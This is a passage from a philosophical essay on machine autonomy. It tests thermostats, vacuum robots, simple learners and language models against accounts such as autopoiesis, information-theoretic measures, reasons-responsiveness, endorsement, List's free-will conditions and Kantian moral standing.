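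The vacuum robot's return to its dock seems similar, since the robot needs charge to drive and must drive to get charge. But this loop does not produce or repair the robot's motors, casing or ten rules. The robot would still be the same robot after a year in a cupboard with a flat battery, whereas a bacterium whose chemistry stopped for good would soon fall apart. A large language model stores billions of numbers, but answering a question does nothing to preserve them. A bacterium can pass this test while a program that speaks fifty languages fails, because complexity makes no difference to the result.

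A candle flame is a harder case, since its heat melts the wax that feeds it. Tomczyk writes that Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde require an agent to set its own boundaries, be the source of its activity, and regulate that activity by norms that come from its own conditions of survival. A bacterium that senses sugar can swim to where there is more of it, but a flame that is running out of wax does nothing about it. Di Paolo calls the ability the flame lacks adaptivity and thinks it comes in degrees, whereas a system either produces itself or does not.

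This means sugar is good for the bacterium whatever anybody wants, while reaching the corner is good for the grid learner only in the sense that a designer assigned it a reward of 10. It is less clear that the bacterium governs itself, since it can't consider whether to go on living or whether a particular sugar is worth swimming towards.

Survival also seems the wrong standard for much of what people do. A firefighter who risks her life to look for a stranger in a burning house may be acting on her deepest convictions. Tomczyk acknowledges that writing a book or voting is hard to explain by the needs of the body, and suggests attributing such actions to the person, a higher-level system with goals of its own. That is plausible, but we then need an account of a person's goals as well as her metabolism.

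### Could an artificial system make itself?

Di Paolo and Iizuka argue that a system whose identity a designer has completely specified can follow only the laws in its design, however adaptive it is. This does not rule out artificial autonomy, because a designer could set up the right conditions and let a system form itself. Their objection is that the robot has no part in making or maintaining itself, whereas Hakli and Mäkelä's concerned a goal that the robot could not give up.

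A very small program can at least imitate self-production. In 1974 Varela, Maturana and Ricardo Uribe described a simulated cell on a grid. A catalyst turns particles of raw material into links, which join into a closed chain around it. The catalyst cannot pass through the chain, but raw material can, so the catalyst keeps making new links that can fill the gaps left when old ones occasionally decay.

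We could write out all of these rules on a page. It is a weak objection that the cell does not produce them, since a bacterium does not produce the laws of chemistry either. A better objection is that the decay is only simulated. If the chain breaks up, the computer runs on as before, and nothing physical has failed to maintain itself. Like the candle flame, the simulated cell also does nothing to find more raw material. Di Paolo and Iizuka insist on the difference between modelling autonomy and producing it, and they consider it an open question whether higher forms of identity are possible without physical self-construction.

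Di Paolo and Iizuka also show how easily an attempt to make a robot's goals internal can go wrong. They evolved a simulated agent that moves left and right beneath falling shapes. An external signal told it whether to catch circles and avoid diamonds or do the reverse, and the best agents succeeded more than 85% of the time. They then added a small oscillating circuit that set the signal according to where the circuit was in its cycle when a shape came into view. The agent now sometimes caught circles and sometimes avoided them, and an observer might have called it capricious.

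This agent gave itself instructions only in a loose sense. The circuit could have sent the same signal by remote control from another room. Moving it inside the agent replaced an outside controller with an inside one, and the rest of the agent followed its signal just as before. The same is true of the thermostat that picks a random target every midnight.

Their second agent used Ashby's principle. It could approach either of two lights, A and B, and its neural network had a range of activity for each. Whenever the activity left both ranges, the connections changed until it returned to one. In 100 trials with both lights, the agent went to B for the first 25, then to A for about 35, and then switched again. No component stored the preference. If the experimenters swapped the lights while the agent was far away, it changed course to follow the light it had been heading for, but if they swapped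 them when it was about to arrive, it carried on to the light now in front of it.

The inner state of Di Paolo and Iizuka's agent and its surroundings both contributed to every choice, so they think it is unhelpful to ask whether an autonomous agent's behaviour has internal or external causes. Wheeler takes a similar point from Dennett. A footballer who uses the wind to bend a free kick into the goal controls the shot, although she does not control the wind. Di Paolo and Iizuka are interested in how their agent alternated between periods of commitment, when it ignored distractions, and periods when small changes could sway it. They still do not call it autonomous, because they fixed the comfortable ranges themselves and most of the agent was not precarious.

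Designers still influence a robot's behaviour when they leave more of the work to evolution. Di Paolo and Iizuka describe an experiment by Elio Tuci, Matt Quinn and Inman Harvey, who wanted robots to use a light to learn where a goal was. The light was next to the goal in half the cases and far from it in the other half. When the researchers rewarded them only for reaching the goal, the robots evolved to ignore the light and always go the same way, which worked half the time. They learned to use the light only after the researchers had given early generations an extra reward for approaching it. So a designer may have to think more to get a system to organise itself, even while dictating less of the result.

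Guckelsberger and Salge propose a value that a machine might have because of its body rather than an assigned task. This value, empowerment, measures how much an agent's actions can affect what it senses later. A vacuum robot wedged under a sofa has little empowerment because all its moves lead to the same sensor readings, and one with a flat battery has none. A robot that maximised empowerment would have a reason to recharge even if none of its rules mentioned the battery. Maximising empowerment is a less arbitrary goal than reaching one corner of a board for a reward. But somebody would still have to program the robot to pursue it, and the robot would not fall apart if it failed.

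### Autonomy in bits

If autonomy comes in degrees, perhaps we can measure it. In *Autonomy*, Bertschinger, Olbrich and colleagues (2007) tentatively proposed measuring it by how much knowing a system's present state helps us predict its next state when we already know the history of its environment. They used entropy, H, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome we are sure of has 0.

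autonomy = H(next state, given the environment) − H(next state, given the environment and the present state)

The thermostat follows fixed rules, so its present state and the temperature together settle its next state. The second term is therefore always zero. Suppose we know only the latest reading. This leaves us uncertain about the heating only between 19 and 21 °C. If 60% of the readings fall in that band, and on and off are equally likely at each of them, the score is

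0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6 bits

A thermostat without this band, which switches at 20 °C, scores zero because the temperature reading always determines what it does. The whole difference comes from one stored value. Bertschinger's later report *Autonomy* (2009) also finds that the measured autonomy of simple systems is closely related to memory.

The thermostat's score depends on the house it is in and on how much of the past we count as known. In a draughty house where only 30% of the readings fall between 19 and 21 °C, the same device scores 0.3 bits. With a full record of readings, we could find the last time the room was below 19 or above 21 °C and work out the stored value. The score would then fall to zero, although the thermostat would behave exactly as before.

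Another difficulty is that Bertschinger and colleagues recommend the measure for systems that cannot influence their environment, whereas the thermostat heats its room. For a system with full control over its environment, they would ignore the environment and measure only how well the system's present state predicts its next one. Suppose the thermostat without a band takes a reading every minute, is on half the time, and changes state once in 60 readings. Its present state then gives about 0.88 bits of information about its next state. The thermostat has no memory, but its next state is predictable because the room warms and cools slowly, so the temperature seldom crosses 20 °C.

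We can find out which of the two is responsible by holding the room at 20.5 °C and setting the heating to "on" by hand. The thermostat with the band leaves it on, and the one without the band turns it off at the next reading. Bertschinger and colleagues define a causal version of their measure for cases like this, where we know how the system and its environment affect each other.

Albantakis (2021), in *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata*, compared these and other measures in tiny artificial agents, each with at most four units between its sensors and its motors. The agents evolved to follow a path on which symbols marked the left and right turns. In the easiest task, each symbol always had the same meaning. In the two harder tasks, the meanings changed from trial to trial, so it helped to work them out and remember them. After 50 separate runs of evolution for each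 task, 97 of the 150 agents could complete every path, and even those that had solved the same task had very different wiring.

With the last four sensor inputs taken as known, the original measure gave nearly 0 bits for the successful agents in the easy task and about 1 bit for those in the harder ones. Albantakis thinks the extra bit is probably the agent's memory of what the symbols mean, and that it might also disappear if the measure included a longer history. Agents that had evolved for the same task scored almost the same whatever their wiring, so the scores depended more on the task than on the individual agent.

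Albantakis computed the causal version from how an agent would respond in every possible state, and it varied considerably among agents that did the same task. A third measure, of how far an agent's inner units caused its movements, did not correlate with any of the other proposed measures of autonomy. Albantakis concludes that two systems could behave identically and still differ widely in autonomy. This agrees with Di Paolo and Iizuka's view that autonomy depends on what a system is as well as what it does, but the measures give conflicting results and there is no obvious way to choose among them.

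An agent can score highly without controlling the states that produce its score. Suppose the thermostat with random targets chooses among four temperatures each midnight, but its heater is disconnected, so no record of the room, however long, would reveal the target. The stored target still perfectly predicts its own value until the next midnight. The original measure therefore gives this thermostat almost 2 bits, more than three times the ordinary thermostat's score, and all of it comes from chance.

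## Which test of autonomy suits machines?

The proposed measures of autonomy rank the same machines differently, and the philosophical tests also give conflicting verdicts. The table shows how six agents do on three of the philosophical tests. "Disputed" means that philosophers disagree about the verdict or that it depends on how the test is read.

| Agent | Moderate reasons-responsiveness | Endorsement | Acceptable history |
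|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Fails | Fails | Disputed |
| Vacuum robot | Fails | Fails | Disputed |
| Grid learner | Fails | Fails | Disputed |
| Two-level robot | Fails | Disputed | Disputed |
| Beth, after the brainwashing | Passes (disputed) | Passes | Fails (disputed) |
| Ordinary adult | Passes | Usually passes | Passes (disputed) |

The two-level robot's rule about its own drives fits the wording of Frankfurt's definition, but it is doubtful that the robot wants anything. Mele would find no bypassing in the machines' histories, whereas Hakli and Mäkelä would object that the machines cannot give up the goals their designers gave them. Frankfurt would ignore history, so he would count Beth as autonomous. If determinism is true, incompatibilists would deny that even an ordinary adult is autonomous.

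Responsiveness distinguishes people from simple machines, but not Beth from other adults. Mele's historical condition does distinguish Beth, but it gives no reason to exclude a machine. Hakli and Mäkelä's condition could exclude both Beth and a machine, but it depends mostly on whether an agent can revise its goals now, which is not really a matter of history.

### Responsiveness and endorsement compared

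Simple machines can too easily pass a test of endorsement that requires only a certain structure. The programmer gave the vacuum robot a second level with one stored standard and one rule, and she would need no more code if the robot worked in a hospital. Responsiveness to reasons requires more code as the surroundings get more complicated, so a machine that responded to as many reasons as a person does would probably not be simple. The pause button gets around this with little code because a person registers the reasons for pressing it, so the test should count only the reasons that the machine registers for itself.

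Beth seems to pass both tests. A reader of *Disambiguating 'Autonomy'* (2009), a philosophy blog post, denied that Beth responds to reasons, because if the brainwashers had made her a committed glamour model instead, she would have pursued that career whether or not she had good reason to. The blogger replied that we should instead hold Beth's current character fixed and ask what she would do if her reasons changed, and that she would do whatever Ann would, since she is Ann's psychological duplicate.

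The blogger is right about how the test works, because Fischer and Ravizza also hold the agent's actual mechanism fixed. A technician could have given the copied grid learner different numbers, but that doesn't show how it responds with the numbers it has. Still, the reader noticed a real limit. The test cannot detect who chose an agent's dispositions, so anyone who wants to exclude Beth has to add a historical condition.

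Such a condition can also help a victim of manipulation. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of Suzy Killmister's work discusses a case in which a hypnotist implants a value that conflicts with the victim's other values. If only attitudes acquired without bypassing count, the implanted value is not part of her own set of values and so does not make that set incoherent. Killmister considers this solution but rejects it.

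Responsiveness is easier to test from outside than endorsement. An observer can run down the robot's battery or put a chair in its way and see what it does. She can try only a few situations, though, and she may have to open the casing to find out whether someone is steering it. Endorsement may not show in behaviour, as the two-level robot illustrated. Even reading that robot's program did not settle whether it endorses anything. Asking the agent is also unreliable, as the experiments on hypnosis and language models showed.

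The tests also fit different human cases. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery, although he believes he ought to turn him in. Harman (2007), in *Discussion of Nomy Arpaly's Unprincipled Virtue*, uses Huck to introduce the philosopher Nomy Arpaly's view that people deserve praise when they respond to what actually makes an action right. On Arpaly's reading, Huck does this out of sympathy for Jim, against his own judgement. A strict endorsement theory implies that Huck is not governing himself when he helps Jim, even though he acts well.

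*Can there be 'unprincipled virtue'?* (2007) defends reflection by arguing that Arpaly confuses unreflective responsiveness with an incomplete and provisional commitment to principles. If so, Huck might already be partly committed to a principle he could not yet state. This is possible, but it makes endorsement even harder to detect, because Huck himself would have denied the commitment.

The endorsement test does better when someone seems to lose control of himself but still responds to reasons. Arpaly, in *Responsibility, Applied Ethics, and Complex Autonomy Theories*, discusses an example from David Velleman. A man meets an old friend to settle a small disagreement, but his replies get sharper until they part in anger. He later realises that weeks of grievances had led to a decision to end the friendship, and he feels that his resentment was speaking, not he. He might well have stopped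 if his friend had fainted, so he was still responsive to reasons to some extent. But he seems to have played no part in the decision himself.

### Requiring both

The best argument for responsiveness is that an agent cannot run its life well, or perhaps at all, if it cannot tell when circumstances require it to act differently. The vacuum robot that drives on past a crying child illustrates this. The best argument for endorsement is that self-government requires a self. A robot that noticed every relevant reason in the household but had no attitude to its own goals would be an excellent tool for whoever set those goals, but it would not be governing itself.

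These arguments are compatible, so we could require both. *Crossing a mesh theory with a reasons-responsive theory* (2016) considers such a combination. A mesh theory requires an agent's motives to fit together in the right way with her values or higher-order attitudes. If we simply added the two requirements together, a programmer could make a responsive robot pass by giving it a second level of attitudes that had no effect on what the robot did.

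A better combination would test whether the agent's endorsement itself responds to reasons. We can do this by changing the reasons for having a goal, not just the reasons for a particular action. The two-level robot has the standard "At 25% charge or less, do not clean" because it might otherwise run flat far from its dock. If someone fits a battery that lasts ten times as long, that reason disappears, but the robot keeps the standard. By contrast, a person who always refuels at a quarter of a tank would probably reconsider the habit after buying a car with a much larger tank.

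The reasoning robot passes a limited version of this test, because it gives up cleaning the rug when the rug threatens a goal it ranks higher. But it fails if we apply the test to the ranking itself. Huck passes if we test for a capacity, since he could come to reject what he was taught about slavery even if he has not done so yet. Beth passes too, so people who think she lacks autonomy will still want a historical condition.

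The combined test also needs a minimum number of values that an agent must be able to revise. Nobody can revise all her values at once, and it is hard to say how many are enough. But a vague minimum here seems better than a vague minimum number of levels in a program, because an agent that can revise more of its goals has more control over what it does.

### Testing for free will

The philosopher Christian List takes a different approach in *Can AI systems have free will?* He counts a system as having free will if it meets three conditions:

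1. It acts on intentional states such as beliefs and desires.
2. It sometimes has more than one course of action open to it.
3. Its intentional states make the difference to what it does.

The third condition has two parts. A committee member's intention to vote yes makes the difference to her raised arm if she would not have raised it without the intention, and would have raised it with the intention in other, similar circumstances. The vacuum robot's low-battery reading makes the difference to its trip home in the same way. The robot would have kept cleaning without the reading, and would have headed for the dock from other rooms with it.

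The requirement to have alternatives looks harder for a deterministic machine to meet, but List argues that whether it has them depends on the level at which we describe it. A coarser description may leave several next steps possible even when a full physical description leaves only one. At 20 °C, for example, the thermostat's heating could be on or off if we leave out the stored value, but only one of these is possible once we include it. This does not give the thermostat a choice, because on List's view open possibilities matter only if the best explanation of the system treats it as an agent choosing among them.

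List therefore excludes both the thermostat and the chess computer. We can say that the chess computer considers its moves and picks the best, but we can also describe it as a function that turns each position into the next. He thinks the second description explains the machine about equally well, so we don't need to speak of choices.

Simple machines will nearly always fail this test, because we can explain each one in a page or two without mentioning beliefs or choices. The trained grid learner is the most likely exception, since "it is heading for the corner" is shorter than a list of 64 numbers. But it is similar enough to the chess computer that List would probably exclude it too.

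This makes free will depend rather heavily on what people can explain. Suppose a company has a robot that nobody can explain except as an agent, and an engineer then discovers that a two-page program produces all its behaviour. The robot's behaviour has not changed, but there is no longer a case for its free will. List can answer that a good explanation is evidence of a real capacity and does not create it, so the engineer has merely corrected a mistake. List would still have to show that a short explanation is evidence against the capacity. Hooker would deny that it is, because he thinks a fully predictable robot can still be an agent.

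List's test also does not test for self-government. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* distinguishes freedom, which generally concerns the ability to act without constraint, from autonomy, which concerns whether the desires behind an action are independent and authentic. Beth has plenty of choices and acts on her intentions, so she would easily pass List's test. The dispute about her is over where her desires came from, and List does not require people to have controlled what shaped them.

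### Leaving it to the community

On another view, machines are autonomous when members of the moral community respond to their actions with what the philosopher P. F. Strawson called reactive attitudes, such as gratitude and resentment. One attraction of this view is that people already treat one another as autonomous without examining anyone's brain. It also requires less of the machine than Fischer and Ravizza's view does, because the machine need not see itself as a fair target of these attitudes.

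But people also swear at printers. *Social robots as depictions of social agents* suggests that people may talk to a robot as if it were a person, while knowing it is a machine, because they treat it as a depiction of an agent. A visitor's anger at a robot receptionist would then be a little like a theatregoer's hatred of Iago, which she doesn't extend to the actor playing him.

Attributing a mind to a robot also differs from holding it answerable. Datteri (2026) points out that people may attribute mental states to a robot while believing that it can act irrationally. So if most people in a survey agreed that a vacuum robot "wants" to find its dock, we would learn little about whether they would accept an excuse from it.

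A defender could reply that only a community's settled attitudes count. In that case, the same vacuum robot could be autonomous in one town and not in the next. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* raises a similar objection to the idea that robots get their moral status from their relations with people. People could then deny even a rational, feeling robot this status by refusing to have anything to do with it.

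The defender could instead require the attitudes to be fitting. This is more plausible, but we then need to know when it is fitting to resent a robot. The obvious answer is when the robot had a good reason to act differently and could have responded to that reason. The test then depends on reasons-responsiveness, and the community's attitudes are at most evidence that a machine has it.

### Basic, autonomous and moral agency

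*Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency* (Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore, 2025) separates three kinds of agency rather than giving a single verdict. Basic agency is the capacity to pursue goals while adapting to one's surroundings, and a bacterium has it without being conscious. Moral agents can guide their actions by moral requirements, and others can hold them responsible when they fail to.

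Autonomous agency comes between these. An autonomous agent must be able to set and rank its own goals, choose among enough worthwhile options, and reflect critically on its values and change them. Its values must be its own, and it needs attitudes such as self-respect.

The requirement of worthwhile options comes from Joseph Raz, who imagined a man stuck in a pit. The man can decide whether to drink a drop of water now or later, but such choices are too trivial for him to direct his own life. If someone pulls him out, he regains his autonomy, although nothing about his mind has changed. Moving the vacuum robot from a small flat to a palace would not help it in this way, because it would apply the same ten rules in every room.

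Formosa and colleagues deny that current AI systems have even basic agency, but grant that they have "basic machine autonomy", which is close to operational autonomy. They argue that designers set the systems' objectives in advance, and that a language model does not learn from events as they happen and cannot critically revise the values it acquired in training. They compare such systems to people who grew up under severe oppression and absorbed its values.

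These reasons are not equally strong. The grid learner learns continuously, updating its numbers after every move, but it is not autonomous, so continuous learning alone would not make a language model autonomous either. Formosa and colleagues also describe current systems as fundamentally reactive. List answers a similar complaint, that many AI systems act only when prompted, by comparing them to a hibernating animal, whose agency is dormant for part of the year but real when it is awake.

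The comparison with oppression is only partly helpful. Oppressed people have interests that their upbringing taught them to neglect, such as deciding whom to marry. It is unclear whether training overrides anything in a language model, and the grid learner had nothing to override. The best of these reasons is that the systems cannot revise their values, since the combined test checks for that ability. Formosa and colleagues argue philosophically, but whether a particular large model can revise its values is partly an empirical question. For the three simple machines, we can answer it by reading the program.

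### What the verdict is for

Philosophers may be able to disagree about autonomy for so long because the word has several meanings. *Disambiguating 'Autonomy'* lists eight that Arpaly distinguishes:

1. Self-control, or acting on one's own best judgement
2. The ability to look after oneself
3. Independence of mind, which blind followers and brainwashed people lack
4. The moral claim that others violate when they hit or rob someone
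5. Authenticity, or acting on one's deep concerns
6. Acting without inner conflict on what one believes to be one's deep concerns
7. A "heroic" autonomy that only exceptional people are supposed to have
8. Responsiveness to reasons

The reader who denied that Beth responds to reasons also suspected that most of these kinds of autonomy come down to responsiveness or to political liberty. The blogger replied that any two of them can vary separately. For example, if a surgeon makes a patient much stronger against his will, the patient can look after himself better, but the surgeon has violated his moral claim. Simple machines support the blogger's view. A vacuum robot that finds its own dock looks after itself better than one that somebody has to plug in, but it has no more independence of mind.

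Given this list, the dispute about Beth also seems to be partly about words. She has lost independence of mind, which by definition depends on history, but she still responds to reasons. The blogger thinks that confusing these two senses leads some philosophers to believe that responsibility depends on a person's past. The confusion may explain part of the belief's appeal, but Mele argues directly for his historical condition on responsibility.

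Arpaly asks what an account of autonomy is supposed to explain. Frankfurt wrote that inner conflict destroyed Agamemnon when he had to choose between his daughter and his army, and Velleman denied that Agamemnon had destroyed himself as an agent. If neither draws a conclusion about blame, or about when others may interfere, it is hard to say what they disagree about. Two people arguing about whether the two-level robot is autonomous could have the same problem, so they should first say what they would do differently if it were.

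People who ask whether a robot is autonomous might want to know whether it can be responsible. According to *Disambiguating 'Autonomy'*, Arpaly thinks that responsiveness to reasons is the only one of the eight kinds of autonomy that responsibility strictly requires. Velleman's example of an angry man supports her view, because the man deserves blame for his rudeness even if he wasn't acting autonomously when resentment made him rude. Velleman's explanation is that the man had a duty to monitor his resentment and autonomously failed to do so.

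Arpaly doubts that this covers every case. The man might never have felt such an urge before and might be shouting before he notices it. If his grievances concern his friend's increasingly immoral behaviour, he may also deserve some credit for breaking off the friendship, and a failure to watch himself could not explain why he deserves it.

Metapsychology's *Unprincipled Virtue*, a review of Arpaly's book, mentions sleepwalking and hypnotised killers as examples that suggest only autonomous actions can deserve blame, a stricter condition than Arpaly's. But a sleepwalker also misses nearly every reason to stop, so his lack of responsiveness to reasons could explain why we excuse him.

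Arpaly's explanation of why we excuse animals is equally simple. When a dog chews up a child's favourite toy dinosaur, a parent may tell her that the dog doesn't understand it was her favourite. The dog doesn't understand "mine" or "dinosaur" either, and we need not ask whether it has second-order desires. The same explanation works for a robot vacuum that swallows an earring. To decide whether to blame a machine, then, we should look at its responsiveness, including to moral reasons, and adding second-order desires makes no difference.

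Respect for choices calls for a different test. According to a clinical guide that Arpaly quotes, doctors should treat a patient as competent to decide about her own treatment when she can understand the relevant facts, appreciate how they bear on her situation, use them rationally to reach a choice, and communicate that choice. An unwilling addict often meets these conditions and may then refuse treatment, even though he does not endorse the desire that moves him.

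The rug robot does not meet the standard for a competent patient. It can display "Keep off the hall rug" and give three jams as its grounds, which looks a little like reasoning and communicating. But it does not appreciate what a jam means for its own situation, so an owner who overrides the rule is not ignoring a competent refusal, though she may damage the brush.

Doctors also speak of increasing a patient's autonomy by giving her more information. Arpaly notes that this is another sense of the word, since Columbus's decision to sail west could be his own even though he knew very little about what lay there. A better dirt sensor would give the vacuum robot more information but would not bring it closer to governing itself.

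### Does autonomy give a machine moral standing?

A being has moral standing if it matters morally in its own right. Babies have moral standing even though they cannot make their own medical decisions, so standing does not require the competence that doctors look for in patients. Bales considers AI systems that already have moral standing and asks whether designing them to serve would violate their autonomy.

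Some Kantians think autonomy itself can provide the standing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out an argument that goes roughly like this:

1. Rational agents can decide whether to act as morality demands.
2. The ability to decide this has absolute value, and it gives absolute value to those who have it.
3. Rational agents can act autonomously on moral principles, and doing so gives them dignity and makes them responsible.
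4. So any rational agent of this kind is a moral person.

Kant based the value of persons on their autonomy, not their species, so a machine that was autonomous in his sense could have that value too.

This conclusion causes trouble when combined with an easier test of autonomy. If one standard and one rule made the two-level robot autonomous, deleting them would be something like killing a person, and a programmer could create a thousand persons by copying a file. Almost everyone will think something has gone wrong here, but there are several ways to respond.

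We could use a stricter test, such as Kant's, which requires the ability to decide whether to follow moral demands. Formosa and colleagues illustrate this with three toasters. The first burns your hand. The second has a warning light because its designer thought about safety. The third, which is imaginary, turns on its light because it has worked out that it ought to warn people. But even this toaster can only make toast and operate a light, and they require a moral agent to reason this way across a wide range of new situations.

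A stricter test of autonomy excludes simple machines, but it also excludes babies and dogs. It is more natural to say that cruelty to a dog wrongs the dog than to agree with Kant that we have only indirect duties regarding animals. He thought we should avoid cruelty to animals because it may make us cruel to one another. If cruelty does wrong the dog, autonomy cannot be necessary for moral standing, though it may be enough.

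Another response is to require consciousness. Frances Kamm, whom the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, thinks that an entity has moral status if it can give us reason to help it for its own sake. She holds that we can help something for its own sake only if it is conscious or able to feel pain. Formosa and colleagues also suggest that we can owe duties only to conscious beings. They do not require pleasure or pain, since a Vulcan who felt neither could still be aware that something had frustrated its interests. On this view, an unconscious machine might one day deliberate well enough to be a limited moral agent, but nobody could wrong it.

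They admit that the suggestion needs more defence, partly because some people think we have duties to ecosystems. The suggestion does explain why nobody wrongs a thermostat by unplugging it, assuming that thermostats are not conscious. But it also changes the role of autonomy from giving a being standing to affecting how we should treat a being that already has it, for instance whether we should ask for its consent or just look after it.

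Consciousness is difficult to detect, though. John Danaher argues that we can never be certain whether a machine has it, so we should give a machine the same consideration as a conscious being that behaves similarly. The vacuum robot's behaviour is nowhere near a dog's, so even this generous standard need not include it.

Finally, we could accept the result. Formosa and colleagues report that Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders would widen moral agency to include artificial systems, and that some philosophers think this is worth accepting despite the conflict with intuition. But that proposal is about which systems count as sources of moral action, so someone can call a badly programmed robot a moral agent without owing it anything.

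Accepting the result for moral standing has much more serious consequences, because a family would have to weigh the robot's claims against those of the child it keeps awake. Even if the claims of such a simple machine were tiny, they would add up, since a large computer could run millions of copies of the two-level robot's program at once.
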